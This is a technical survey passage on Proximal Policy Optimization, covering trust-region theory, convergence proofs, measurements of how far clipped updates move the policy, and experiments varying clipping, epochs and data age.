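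The same thing can happen with continuous actions, where the policy is usually a bell curve. Suppose the old curve has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the recorded action is 0. A curve ten times narrower, with its mean moved to about 0.21, gives that action the same probability density, so the ratio is again 1, but the KL divergence is about 50.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The theorem concerns the worst policy that satisfies the constraint, and Wang and colleagues don't show that PPO's gradient steps lead there. A real batch also contains other actions from similar states, and their samples would work against such a change by losing or regaining gradient as their own ratios moved. Still, the result shows that keeping the recorded ratios in range doesn't guarantee that the policies are close in KL divergence. One remedy Wang and colleagues propose is to trigger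 clipping by the KL divergence in the sampled state instead of the ratio.

### The case for total variation

Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, replied that the TRPO guarantee rests on total variation and KL is only a convenient substitute, so unbounded KL is the wrong thing to worry about. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise treats total variation as the measure that arises naturally from the performance bound. In the example with the vanishing third action, total variation stays at 0.2 however close to zero that action's probability gets.

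Sun and colleagues prove that if the probability ratio ρ stays within the clip range for every state and action, the total variation distance between the old and new policies is at most ε. A direct calculation tightens the bound to ε/2, because total variation is half the average of |ρ − 1| under the old policy. With ε = 0.2, the bound is 0.1.

That answers the objection about KL, but it has two limitations. First, the condition covers all actions, including those the batch never sampled. The narrow bell curve fails it because its total variation from the old curve is about 0.8, even though the recorded action's ratio is 1. Second, even perfect clipping would not be enough for the TRPO bound, since it still allows a total variation of 0.1, which gives the penalty of 396. To bring α down to 0.005 at γ = 0.99, every ratio would have to stay between 0.99 and 1.01. Sun and colleagues also concede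 that clipping doesn't keep the ratios in range in practice.

They point out that under this theory the guarantee weakens with each further epoch until it is empty. Since nobody can compute the largest total variation over all states, they derived a bound from a quantity that a batch can estimate, the average ratio deviation:

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big\{\mathbb{E}[\rho A] - \frac{\xi\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}|\rho - 1|\Big\}.$$

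Both averages are over the old policy's states and actions. The proof bounds the difference between the two policies' state distributions by γ/(1 − γ) times the average deviation, then multiplies that bound by the largest advantage.

This bound is easier to measure than TRPO's but worse for certifying improvement. Because the old policy's average advantage is zero, E[ρA] equals E[(ρ − 1)A], which is at most ξ times the average deviation. At γ = 0.99 the penalty is 99ξ times that deviation, so the right-hand side is never positive, however small the update. The same holds for any γ of 0.5 or more. The penalty shrinks only in proportion to the change in policy, whereas TRPO's shrinks with the square of the change and so drops below the gain for a small enough change.

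The bound does give a reason to monitor the average of |ρ − 1| and stop training on a batch when it grows. Sun and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea, which removes clipping and stops once the average passes a threshold. They acknowledge that the theoretical coefficient would make steps too small, and they use a threshold of 0.25 because it worked well across their tasks. With ξ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty at that threshold is about 2,475, while the return can change by at most 100.

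### Convergence proofs

A convergence proof describes where the policy ends up over a whole run, whether or not each update improves it. Most such proofs show convergence to a *stationary point*, where the gradient of the true return is zero. That point may be the best policy, a local maximum that falls short of it, or a plateau. Proofs of *global* convergence show that the policy converges to the best one, but they need stronger assumptions.

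The main difficulty in proving guarantees for PPO is that it reuses one finite batch. After the first gradient step, the parameters depend on the particular samples in that batch, so further gradients computed from the same samples are no longer independent estimates. Several proofs avoid this problem.

*PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) proves global convergence for a variant of clipped PPO. The proof for policies stored as a table assumes exact advantages and infinitely many visits to every state and action. It also replaces ordinary gradient steps with mirror descent, which multiplies each action's probability by a factor and rescales, so changing the policy in one state doesn't affect the others. The version for neural networks first finds an improved policy by mirror descent, then fits a two-layer network to it. PPO does both at once, and separating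 them makes the analysis tractable. The paper also shows that the clip range affects only a constant in the convergence rate.

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Global Convergence of PPO-Clip*, also prove that PPO-Clip converges quickly to the best policy, for softmax policies with an added KL penalty. But they analyse a deterministic version with exact gradients and no critic, so there is no sampled batch to reuse and no sampling error.

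Jin, Li and Wang (2024), in *On Stationary Point Convergence of PPO-Clip*, come closer to practice. They analyze the actual clipped objective, allow a fixed number of steps for each old policy, and make assumptions mild enough for neural networks. With learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace, the gradient of the true return approaches zero, up to a term for bias in the sampling and the advantage estimates. The guarantee is limited because they take the size of that term as given and don't derive how large it becomes when every step uses the same finite batch. They suggest that PPO could beat ordinary policy gradient where data are hard to collect, but their bound is larger for PPO by a factor equal to the number of steps per batch.

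Two proofs from 2026 do take on the finite batch. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, set aside the link to TRPO and treat each iteration as one correct policy gradient step followed by increasingly biased ones. Write g for the expected clipped gradient. Their central result is that its error grows at most linearly with the distance the parameters have moved:

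$$\big|\nabla J(\theta) - g(\theta, \theta_{\text{old}})\big| \le R\,|\theta - \theta_{\text{old}}|.$$

For exact gradients, with B batches, K steps per batch and a small enough learning rate η, this leads to a bound on the smallest squared gradient reached during the run:

$$\min |\nabla J|^2 \le \frac{2\Delta_0}{\eta B K} + \frac{1}{3}\,\eta^2 K^2 R^2 G^2.$$

Here Δ₀ is the gap between the starting return and the best one, and R and G are constants of the problem. Doubling the number of steps per batch halves the first term and quadruples the second, so reuse helps up to a point and then hurts. The bound depends on η and K only through their product, so halving the learning rate and doubling the steps leaves it unchanged. On this account, PPO's extra steps mainly compensate for a learning rate that is too small, without requiring new data. If the learning rate is already ideal, extra steps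 can be harmful. In the paper's example of a simple parabola, one step reaches the top and any biased step afterwards leads away from it.

Their full theorem covers many epochs of reshuffled minibatches on one batch. It adds error terms for sampling noise and for the critic that more training doesn't remove. They call the constants "huge" and assume that the critic's error stays below a fixed level. They also assume symmetric clipping, so the theorem strictly covers a variant of PPO in which a sample loses its gradient whenever its ratio leaves the range, whatever the sign of its advantage. They describe this change as minor, but it gives the same gradient as clipping without the minimum, which Wang and colleagues found to perform extremely badly.

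*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps PPO's actual clipping rule and lets the critic learn alongside the policy. It bounds the policy's gradient and the critic's error over a run with K updates per batch. Unlike standard PPO, the algorithm it analyzes recomputes the advantages before every update and trains the critic on complete returns.

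The result has three error floors for the policy, in addition to errors that pass through the critic. One floor comes from reusing a finite batch, and in the basic theorem it depends on the number of possible rollouts. With two actions and 20 steps, the batch would need more than 262,144 rollouts before its size made any difference. A version for small tabular problems uses the number of states and actions instead. Another floor comes from policy drift and grows with episode length.

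The third comes from clipping and is proportional to (1 + 1/ε)². Narrowing the clip range from 0.2 to 0.1 raises that factor from 36 to 121 because, for a given distance between the policies, a narrower range discards more of the gradient. This contradicts the usual intuition that a narrow range is cautious. Su and colleagues warn that the increase is a property of their upper bound and may not hold for the actual error. In practice, a narrower range may also reduce the distance between the policies, which this comparison holds fixed.

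Holding it fixed is the largest assumption in the proof. Su and colleagues require the average KL divergence from the old policy to stay within a set limit at every update, and every action to keep a minimum probability. Clipping enforces neither requirement, as the example of the vanishing third action shows. They describe a stopping rule that can certify that the divergence stays within the limit in their setting, but say that the usual check, which estimates the divergence from recorded actions, does not. Their guarantee therefore applies to runs where the policy stays close to the old one for some other reason, such as a small learning rate or few epochs.

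## Measurements of how far each update moves the policy

Researchers who logged PPO's updates usually found that the policy changed little on average, but that some probability ratios moved far outside the clip range. Clipping limits only the incentive to move a ratio, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes, so how far the ratios move depends on the task, the learning rate and the number of epochs.

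Researchers usually compare the policy at the end of training on a batch with the policy that collected it. They might record the largest probability ratio in the batch, the share of ratios outside the clip range, or the KL divergence averaged over states. The same update can look large by one of these measures and small by another. Most of the evidence comes from MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the policy controls the joints of a simulated body that has to run, hop or walk.

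### Ratios outside the clip range

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, measured how far each update moved the policy while training a simulated humanoid to walk. OpenAI's PPO code contains nine additions that the 2017 paper treats as minor details or omits, such as rescaled rewards, normalized observations and a learning rate that shrinks during training. They compared this full version with PPO-M, which keeps the clipped objective but drops the additions, and with TRPO, which limits the average KL divergence directly. They also tested PPO-NoClip, which can use the additions but has no clipping.

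Each batch had 2,048 time steps, and both clipped versions, full PPO and PPO-M, trained on it for 10 epochs. At every 25th update, Engstrom and colleagues logged the largest ratio and the mean KL divergence. The largest ratio repeatedly exceeded the limit of 1.2 in both versions. It also exceeded 1.2 in TRPO, which has no limit on the ratio. The mean divergence stayed small in both versions of PPO compared with TRPO's limit of 0.07 on this task.

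Engstrom and colleagues took these measurements on the same states the policy had trained on, which could have made the figures misleading. They therefore repeated the measurements on rollouts that were not used in the update and got nearly identical results.

Wang and colleagues measured more tasks, with ten runs of each. On Hopper (a one-legged robot), Reacher (a robot arm) and Walker2d (a two-legged robot), over 30% of the ratios were outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 at the end of a batch. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost every task. The condition under which the rest of the batch pushes a clipped ratio further out held for 25% to 45% of samples, which helps to explain these large ratios.

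Sun and colleagues found an even wider spread on Ant, a four-legged walker. They set ε to 0.1, the value that gave PPO its best performance on this task, and reduced the learning rate steadily to zero over training. The ratios should have stayed between 0.9 and 1.1, but they ranged from about 0.007 to 4.48. At the lower extreme, the new policy was about 150 times less likely than the old policy to choose the recorded action. The range widened as they added epochs, even with the same ε and learning rate schedule.

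Xie and colleagues found the same pattern more recently. They plotted each sample's probability ratio over successive epochs for PPO and for Simple Policy Optimization, which pushes ratios back when they leave the range instead of clipping them. PPO's ratios moved outside the clipping range, while those of Simple Policy Optimization stayed closer to the limits.

### How a small average and a large maximum fit together

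A rare action can have a large ratio without much effect on the policy. If training raises an action's probability from 0.001 to 0.004, its ratio is 4, but the policy still selects other actions 99.6% of the time, and the KL divergence in that state is only about 0.0016.

With continuous actions, almost every update produces some large ratios. Suppose the policy is a bell curve and an update moves its centre by s standard deviations, without changing its width. The KL divergence is then s²/2. For actions drawn from the old policy, the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve too:

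$$\log \rho \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(-\tfrac{s^2}{2},\; s^2\right), \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{s^2}{2}.$$

The spread of the log ratios is therefore √(2 KL), which is much larger than the divergence itself when the divergence is small. A divergence of 0.02, for example, gives a spread of 0.2. The same formula holds for actions with many components, such as the humanoid's 17, if s is the total distance moved. For a batch of 2,048 samples in which every state has the same divergence, it gives these values:

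| KL divergence | Total variation | Ratios outside 0.8 to 1.2 | Typical largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.03 | 1% | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 15% | 1.6 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 31% | 1.9 |
| 0.07 | 0.15 | 59% | 3.3 |

So it is not surprising that TRPO exceeds a ratio limit of 1.2 while staying within a divergence limit of 0.07. Wang and colleagues found 30% of ratios out of range, which would require a divergence of only about 0.02, the upper end of normal according to the ICLR Blog Track guide.

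Their largest ratios are harder to explain this way. A typical maximum of 4 would require a divergence of about 0.095 in every state. More likely, the updates are uneven, and the policy changes much more in a few states than it does on average. Wang and colleagues also logged the largest divergence in any sampled state and found that it grew during training, which is consistent with uneven updates.

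Changing the width of the bell curve also spreads out the ratios. Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* that if the new curve is slightly wider than the old one, the ratios have a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. With a single action component and a curve 10% wider, the KL divergence is only 0.009. But a batch of 2,048 samples will usually include an action about 3.5 standard deviations from the centre, where the ratio is 2.6.

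A narrower curve has the opposite effect. If its width shrinks by 10%, no ratio can exceed 1.11, but the ratio for the action 3.5 standard deviations out falls to 0.26. Policies often become less random as they improve, which may explain why the range on Ant was so lopsided.

In tests by Sun and colleagues, the extremes of the ratios were a poor guide to their average deviation from 1. They compared two rules for ending training on a batch early, one with a threshold of 0.05 on estimated KL divergence and the other with a threshold of 0.25 on the average of |ρ − 1|. The two rules produced very similar ranges of ratios, but the average deviation was much smaller under the KL rule.

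The average ratio ρ of new to old action probabilities can't measure how far an update moves the policy. Its expectation under the old policy is always exactly 1, however different the new policy is, because the new probabilities must also add up to 1. Measuring the distance requires a quantity in which increases and decreases don't cancel, such as |ρ − 1| or the KL divergence.

### What sets the size of an update

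Engstrom and colleagues argue that the size of PPO's updates depends mostly on how the optimizer maximizes the objective, and less on the clipping in it. Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step and never undoes an earlier one, so the optimizer's step size determines how far the policy moves before clipping takes effect.

The learning rate strongly affects how far each update moves the policy because PPO usually uses Adam, which rescales gradients so that each parameter moves by roughly the learning rate or less per step. On the humanoid task, full PPO had an initial learning rate of 0.00015. At that rate, a parameter could move by about 0.05 over the 320 steps on a batch if every step moved it in the same direction.

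The best evidence for this argument comes from Garg and colleagues, who trained PPO without clipping the ratios, the critic's updates or large gradients. On eight MuJoCo tasks, they measured the mean KL divergence after 320 gradient steps on each batch. With a small learning rate tuned for this version, the divergence stayed as well controlled as in ordinary PPO. It also stayed under control with 20 or 30 epochs per batch, although the ratios became more heavy-tailed. Beyond 30 epochs, successive policies often diverged.

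Wang and colleagues concluded instead that clipping does restrain the policy, even though it can't enforce its stated limit. When they widened the clip range to ε = 0.6 or removed clipping, the largest ratios and divergences became much bigger than in ordinary PPO. With ε = 0.6, the KL divergence in the worst state could reach 40.

The two results are compatible if clipping and a small learning rate can partly substitute for each other. Engstrom and colleagues' search for the settings with the highest reward gives some evidence that they can. On the humanoid, the best learning rate without clipping was 0.00002, less than a seventh of the rate for full PPO. On Hopper and Walker2d, it was about a fifth. The search also changed other settings, so the difference may not be due to clipping alone, but it suggests that clipping lets PPO use a higher learning rate before its updates become harmful.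 Someone who removes clipping and keeps the old learning rate should expect much larger updates.

Early stopping limits policy movement more directly than clipping does. Sun and colleagues logged probability ratios on four MuJoCo tasks, and PPO's were poorly bounded on at least Ant and the two humanoid tasks. Both of their early stopping rules kept the ratios well bounded on all four tasks. The version with the KL rule still used clipping, so the improvement came from adding the stopping rule.

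### How the distance changes during a run

The size of PPO's updates changes during training, so a single measurement can be misleading. In the humanoid experiment, full PPO's mean divergence rose until about halfway through training and then fell, and Garg and colleagues saw the same pattern. PPO-M's divergence kept rising. Both versions use the same clipped objective, so the difference must come from the additions and the tuned settings. Full PPO's shrinking learning rate is a plausible cause of the later decline, though Engstrom and colleagues didn't isolate its effect.

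Updates can also become very small. Trivedi, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?*, trained humanoids for 10 million steps in nine runs and logged the average ratio and its upper tail. In PPO, both fell during training to around 1 or below. They call this *update shrinkage* and link it to an early plateau in PPO's performance.

Their alternative applies the clip range to the square root of the ratio. Its upper tail stayed stable, and it kept improving. They take this as evidence that PPO's updates had become too conservative. But updates may also be small because the policy has stopped improving, and the logs don't show which came first. Clipping the square root also allows a wider range of ratios for a given ε. At ε = 0.2, it allows ratios from 0.64 to 1.44 before a sample can lose its gradient, which could explain some of the difference.

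Shrinking updates reduce staleness, so the data become closer to on-policy late in such a run, whatever the effect on the reward.

### States outside the current minibatch

PPO checks the ratio only on samples in the current minibatch, but a gradient step changes the whole network, so it can also change what the policy does in other states. This change is called *policy churn*. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) introduced the term after measuring the effect in DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, on Atari games. In a typical run, a single gradient update changed the highest-valued action in about 10% of all states.

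That figure doesn't apply to PPO. DQN's preferred action can switch when two nearly equal values change slightly, whereas a similarly small change to a PPO policy would only shift some probabilities a little. But PPO also uses one network for all states, so an update based on some states can change the policy in others.

*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) measures churn directly by averaging how much an update changes the network's output on a set of reference states outside the current minibatch. For a small step, the change at a reference state depends on how closely the output's gradient at that state aligns with the gradients at the training states, and is zero if they are at right angles to it.

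Churn can undo the effect of clipping because successive changes to a ratio multiply. Suppose a sample has a ratio of 1.15 after its own gradient step, which is inside the clipping range. If a later minibatch from the same batch makes its action another 10% more likely, the ratio rises to 1.27, which is outside it. PPO doesn't recompute the ratio until the sample comes up again in the next epoch, so if this happens in the last epoch, the change is never checked.

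The study found clear policy churn in PPO on MuJoCo and on the DeepMind Control tasks, a similar set of simulated bodies. To reduce churn, it then added a penalty at each step on the KL divergence between the current policy and the policy one step earlier, measured on a second random minibatch. This greatly reduced churn throughout training, and PPO's performance improved on most tasks, which suggests that at least some of the churn was harmful.

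The probabilities of unsampled actions can drift beyond the trust region even in a state that the minibatch contains, as *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes.

In the humanoid experiment, churn changed the policy on held-out states that PPO had not used in the update, but the mean divergence there was about the same as on training states. This result covers one task with well-tuned settings.

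### When the network stops telling states apart

Clipping becomes much less effective when a policy network loses its ability to distinguish between states. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO on six Atari games and four MuJoCo tasks with standard architectures and settings, varying the number of epochs per batch and running each configuration five times.

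The last hidden layer of a policy network represents each state as a list of numbers called *features*. Moalla and colleagues tracked the *feature rank*, the number of independent directions needed to account for 99% of the variation in these features across a batch. A low rank means that the network represents different states in nearly the same way. The rank declined in five of the six games and in seven of the eight MuJoCo settings, which paired each simulated body with two types of network unit. Extra epochs sped up the deterioration, but collapse also occurred with fewer epochs if training ran long enough.

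In three of the games and on three of the four bodies, the policy's performance collapsed as well. At that point most units in the layer were inactive, and the network produced nearly the same, highly random distribution over actions in every state.

Around the collapse, ratios fell far below the lower clip limit, 1 − ε. Moalla and colleagues took many points from training runs on the Atari game Phoenix and plotted the average of the ratios below this limit against the rank of the features. There was no clear relationship while the rank was high, but the average fell sharply once the rank dropped to single digits.

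They use a small example to explain why. Suppose the network has a single working feature, with value 1 in state x and 2 in state y. There are two actions, each with probability 0.5 in both states. The batch contains one sample from each state, both with the same action and a positive advantage. One parameter controls the action's probability in both states, and its effect on y is twice as strong. State y reaches the ratio limit of 1.2 first, and its sample stops contributing. But the ratio for x is only 1.10, so its sample keeps changing the shared parameter. By the time x reaches 1.2, the ratio for y is 1.38.

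If x and y had separate features, each could stop near its own limit. Clipping relies on updates in different states being mostly independent, but a collapsed network makes them almost completely dependent. If the feature had opposite signs in x and y, the two updates would oppose each other, and one could push the other sample's probability below its starting value.

The count by Wang and colleagues shows that in ordinary training, gradients from different samples often align enough to push clipped ratios further outside the clipping range. If the network has collapsed, this alignment can become extreme.

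Moalla and colleagues tested the connection by adding a penalty for changing the features too far from those of the policy that collected the batch. On Phoenix and NameThisGame, the penalty kept the rank higher, brought the ratios closer to the clip range and prevented performance from collapsing. Letting the policy and the critic share hidden layers had similar benefits in both games, but made the features and the ratios much worse in Gravitar, where rewards are rare. These interventions support a causal link, although Moalla and colleagues limit that claim mainly to the period around collapse.

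After a full collapse, the policy hardly changes, so the ratios return to the clip range. If every logged ratio is close to 1, the policy may no longer be able to learn.

### Which measurement matters for "nearly on-policy"

Data are nearly on-policy if the current policy would probably have made the same choices in the same states. Total variation measures this directly, because the random draws of the old and new policies can be paired, as in the TRPO proof, so that both choose the same action with probability one minus the total variation. In the bell-curve table, a KL divergence of 0.02 corresponds to a total variation of 0.08, so the paired policies would choose the same action in 92% of decisions.

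The average of |ρ − 1|, which is twice the average total variation, is therefore the best of the logged quantities for this purpose, and mean KL divergence is a reasonable substitute. The largest ratio is a poor guide because it depends on the rarest actions in the batch and tends to rise with batch size, even if the policies are no further apart. It matters more for training stability, because one sample with a large ratio can dominate a gradient estimate. Garg and colleagues argue that clipping helps mainly by removing such outliers.

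Measurements at the end of a batch also overstate how stale the data were during most of the training on that batch. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, so if the policy moves steadily in one direction, the divergence halfway through is about a quarter of its final value.

By this standard, well-tuned PPO on the MuJoCo tasks is close to on-policy for individual decisions. It is less so over whole rollouts, because small differences accumulate. Two policies that agree on 92% of decisions would make ten matching choices in a row only about 43% of the time. This is a strict measure for a robot, since two slightly different joint movements usually lead to almost the same position, but it is fair where one different action changes everything that follows.

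The average divergence can also be small even when the policy has changed completely in a few states. If those states are important, such as the moment before a fall, the batch is badly out of date where accurate data matter most. The largest divergence in any state shows this better than the largest ratio, because divergence accounts for every action available in a state.

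## Experiments that vary clipping, epochs and the age of data

PPO's policy usually changes only a little, on average, while it trains on a batch. To test whether larger changes or older data would make learning worse, researchers have altered one ingredient of PPO at a time and compared the rewards. Their results suggest that something has to limit how fast the policy changes, but a low learning rate, a KL penalty or early stopping can often replace clipping. The best number of passes over a batch is less settled, partly because each extra pass normally trains the critic as well as the policy.

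### Removing clipping

In 2017, Schulman and colleagues compared several ways of restraining PPO's updates on seven simulated robot tasks. They trained each version three times per task, for a million time steps, and rescaled the rewards so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. These are the averages over the 21 runs:

| Restraint | Settings | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
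| KL penalty, adjusted after each batch | Target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| KL penalty, fixed | β = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |
| None | | −0.39 |

The gap in average score between no restraint and the lowest-scoring penalty is about five times the gap between that penalty and the best clip range. However, half cheetah alone made the average without restraint negative. If the other six tasks scored at least 0 on average, half cheetah must have scored −2.7 or lower, and PPO may have learned the other six reasonably well without restraint.

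Engstrom and colleagues got a very different result in 2020. Their comparison included the full and stripped-down versions of PPO from the previous section, PPO without clipping, TRPO, and TRPO+, which is TRPO with the additions from OpenAI's PPO code. They trained at least 80 agents for each of these average rewards:

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
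| PPO-NoClip | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| PPO-M (clipping, no additions) | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO+ | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

Engstrom and colleagues conclude that PPO doesn't need clipping to perform well. Their results support this better on Humanoid and Hopper than on Walker2d. PPO did slightly better without clipping on Humanoid, but the 95% confidence intervals with and without clipping overlap there and on Hopper. On Walker2d the intervals are well apart, and removing clipping reduced the reward by 13%.

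Tuning explains most of the disagreement. Schulman and colleagues searched for the best ε, β and divergence target, but kept the other settings fixed, including a learning rate of 0.0003. Engstrom and colleagues retuned PPO after removing clipping, and the lower learning rates they chose suggest that the 2017 rate was four to five times too high for an unclipped version on Walker2d and Hopper. The 2017 result therefore shows the effect of removing clipping without adjusting anything else, while the 2020 result shows how well PPO can do once the other settings compensate. The 2020 search also capped the size of each gradient in the unclipped version, which may have partly substituted for clipping.

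A much larger search by Andrychowicz and colleagues is more favourable to clipping. On each of five MuJoCo tasks, they tried 2,000 random combinations of policy objective, learning rate, number of passes and objective-specific settings. They judged each objective by its 95th-percentile score, roughly the score to expect from the best of 20 random tries. PPO's clipped objective came first on four tasks and was among the best on the fifth. The plain policy gradient and V-trace, which weights each sample by its probability ratio but caps the weight, did worst on every task. Neither method stops a sample from changing the policy further once its action has become much more likely.

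Andrychowicz and colleagues think these two methods failed because they couldn't handle data that became off-policy during an iteration. The lowest learning rate they tried, 0.00003, was within the range that suited the unclipped version in 2020, but only a fifth of the combinations used it. Their score also averaged the reward over the whole run, which penalizes slow learning. So the two studies are compatible if clipping mainly makes good settings easier to find and allows faster learning. A clip range of ε = 0.2 or 0.3 worked reasonably well on all five tasks, although 0.1 or 0.5 was better on some.

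### The additions in OpenAI's code

In the 2020 table, the additions changed reward more than the choice between PPO and TRPO did. Adding them to TRPO raised its reward by 259 on Walker2d, 423 on Hopper and 444 on Humanoid. With the additions, switching from TRPO to PPO raised reward by 242 on Walker2d and 47 on Hopper, and lowered it by 224 on Humanoid. The original comparison had given the additions only to PPO, so it could not show that PPO's advantage over TRPO came from clipping, as people had believed.

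Engstrom and colleagues had enough computing power to test only four of the nine additions separately. They trained agents on Humanoid and Walker2d with all 16 combinations of the four, and chose the best learning rate for each combination. Andrychowicz and colleagues later tested most of the nine in their own search.

| Addition | Engstrom and colleagues | Andrychowicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
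| Limit how far the critic's predictions move | Not among those with a clear effect | Harmful at every limit tested |
| Divide rewards by a running measure of their spread | Important | Not tested |
| Set the networks' starting weights in a special way | Important | Small weights in the policy's last layer raised Humanoid scores by 66% |
| Reduce the learning rate during training | Important | Small gains, except 15% on Ant |
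| Cut off extreme rewards | Not tested separately | Not tested |
| Normalize observations | Not tested separately | Crucial on every task except Hopper |
| Cut off extreme observations | Not tested separately | Little evidence of a benefit |
| Use tanh units in the networks | Not tested separately | Best of six types |
| Cap the size of each gradient | Not tested separately | Small gain |

Some of the additions affect how far the policy moves. A falling learning rate shrinks the updates directly. Small starting weights make the agent begin with moderate random actions that hardly depend on what it observes. Others, such as normalizing observations, make the networks easier to train and have no obvious connection to the age of the data. A comparison that changes several of these additions along with clipping therefore can't show how much staying near the old policy helps.

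### Other ways to limit an update

Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) replaced clipping with a fixed KL penalty in *Phasic Policy Gradient* and got very similar results. They used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, and a variant of PPO that trains the policy and critic in separate phases. In the 2017 comparison, the same kind of penalty had done somewhat worse than clipping.

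Cobbe and colleagues normalized their rewards, and they suspect that clipping matters more when rewards are badly scaled. The objective weighs a penalty against the advantages, so if every reward becomes ten times larger and nothing rescales the advantages, the same β restrains the policy only a tenth as much. A clip range depends only on the probabilities, so larger rewards don't loosen it.

Early stopping did better than clipping in experiments by Sun and colleagues. They compared their unclipped algorithm, Early Stopping Policy Optimization (ESPO), with PPO over five runs per task. PPO used its best clip range and a falling learning rate. ESPO scored much higher on Ant, Humanoid, HumanoidStandup and Walker2d, where it kept improving after PPO stopped at about a million steps. It also scored higher on three humanoid tasks from the DeepMind Control suite.

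Adding a KL stopping rule to ordinary clipped PPO also helped a lot on Ant, HalfCheetah and both MuJoCo humanoid tasks. But keeping the policy closer to the one that gathered the data was not always better. Without clipping, the rule based on |ρ − 1| did better than KL rules with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.05, even though the 0.05 rule kept the policy much closer.

ESPO's advantage over PPO also depends on how much data each update uses. When Sun and colleagues ran PPO with ten workers and averaged their gradients, its performance rose sharply on Ant and both humanoid tasks. On Ant, it overtook single-worker ESPO. The extra workers supply more data per update, which makes the gradient less noisy. Noisy gradients may therefore cause some of the harm that seems to come from overly large updates.

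Tan and colleagues tested the opposite change in 2024, asking whether PPO should sometimes move its parameters further than training on a batch does. Their *outer-PPO* first trains on the batch, then treats the total change in the parameters as a single proposed step. Ordinary PPO applies that step unchanged, while outer-PPO can multiply it or add momentum from earlier steps. For example, if training moved a parameter from 1.00 to 1.02, a multiplier of 1.5 would put it at 1.03.

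Momentum and multipliers other than 1 each improved significantly on a heavily tuned PPO in two sets of tasks, Brax and Jumanji, but not in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. So the policy that clipped training ends with is not always the best one to use next. This doesn't show that distance from the old policy is harmless, because the new policy collects the next batch and the ratios start again at 1.

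### How many passes over a batch

In most MuJoCo experiments, several passes over the data work better than one. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared 1, 3 and 10 passes, with batches of 512 to 4,096 steps and a range of learning rates, and found that making more than one pass was crucial for learning quickly from limited experience.

They also compared four ways of dividing a batch. Two kept stretches of rollout together in minibatches, one in a fixed order and the other shuffled. The other two shuffled individual steps, and the one that also recalculated the advantages before each pass did best of the four.

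In these experiments, every extra pass trained the policy and critic together. Cobbe and colleagues separated them with an algorithm called Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG). It has one network for the policy and another for the critic, and alternates between two phases:

1. In the policy phase, PPG collects 32 batches, one after another. It trains the policy on each with PPO's clipped objective and trains the critic on the same batch, with a separate number of passes for each.
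2. In the auxiliary phase, PPG trains the critic again on all 32 batches. It also trains the policy network to predict returns through an extra output, while a KL penalty holds the action probabilities close to what they were.

The extra output is meant to give the policy network useful features, which ordinary PPO gets by sharing layers between the policy and the critic. The policy does not use this output to choose actions.

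Cobbe and colleagues tried one to six passes over the data on Procgen, and ordinary PPO did best with three. When they varied only the policy's passes in Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), one pass was almost always best or close to it. More passes in PPG's auxiliary phase kept helping up to about six. They concluded that PPO benefits from its second and third passes mainly because these train the critic.

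The auxiliary phase can reuse data that would be far too old for PPO's policy updates. It trains on 32 batches of 65,536 time steps, about 2.1 million steps from 32 successive policies, without updating the targets as it goes. The phase makes the critic more accurate and also improves the policy's features. Cobbe and colleagues think the improved features matter more on Procgen.

Even a single pass isn't strictly on-policy, because PPG spreads it over eight gradient steps. Cobbe and colleagues point out that the result also depends on the learning rate, because extra policy passes become useful if the rate is too low. In the 2026 analysis by Döring and colleagues, extra steps likewise mainly make up for a learning rate that is too low.

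Based on these findings, *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2021) suggests starting with one policy pass and tuning the learning rate first when a new task has small batches. It also suggests watching the share of ratios that PPO clips, because a share far above 10% with one pass, or 20% with several, often means that the learning rate is too high.

### Training on older data

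OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, shows how PPO performs on old data in a very large training run. A game could take up to two hours, so waiting for complete games from the latest policy would have allowed only one update every two hours. The system instead played and trained at the same time, so its training data were always slightly old.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that early versions of its system sent each game for training only after it had finished. By then, some of the data were thousands of gradient steps old, and their gradients "were often useless or destructive". The final system sent data after about 30 seconds of play and fetched new parameters about once a minute.

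To measure how the age of data affects learning, the team held the data in a queue before training on it. They counted age in policy versions, which were about 32 gradient steps apart. A delay of about eight versions, only a few minutes in a project that lasted months, slowed learning significantly. These tests covered about a week of early training at an eighth of the scale of OpenAI's later large run, so they don't show how old the data can be before it hinders the training of a nearly finished policy.

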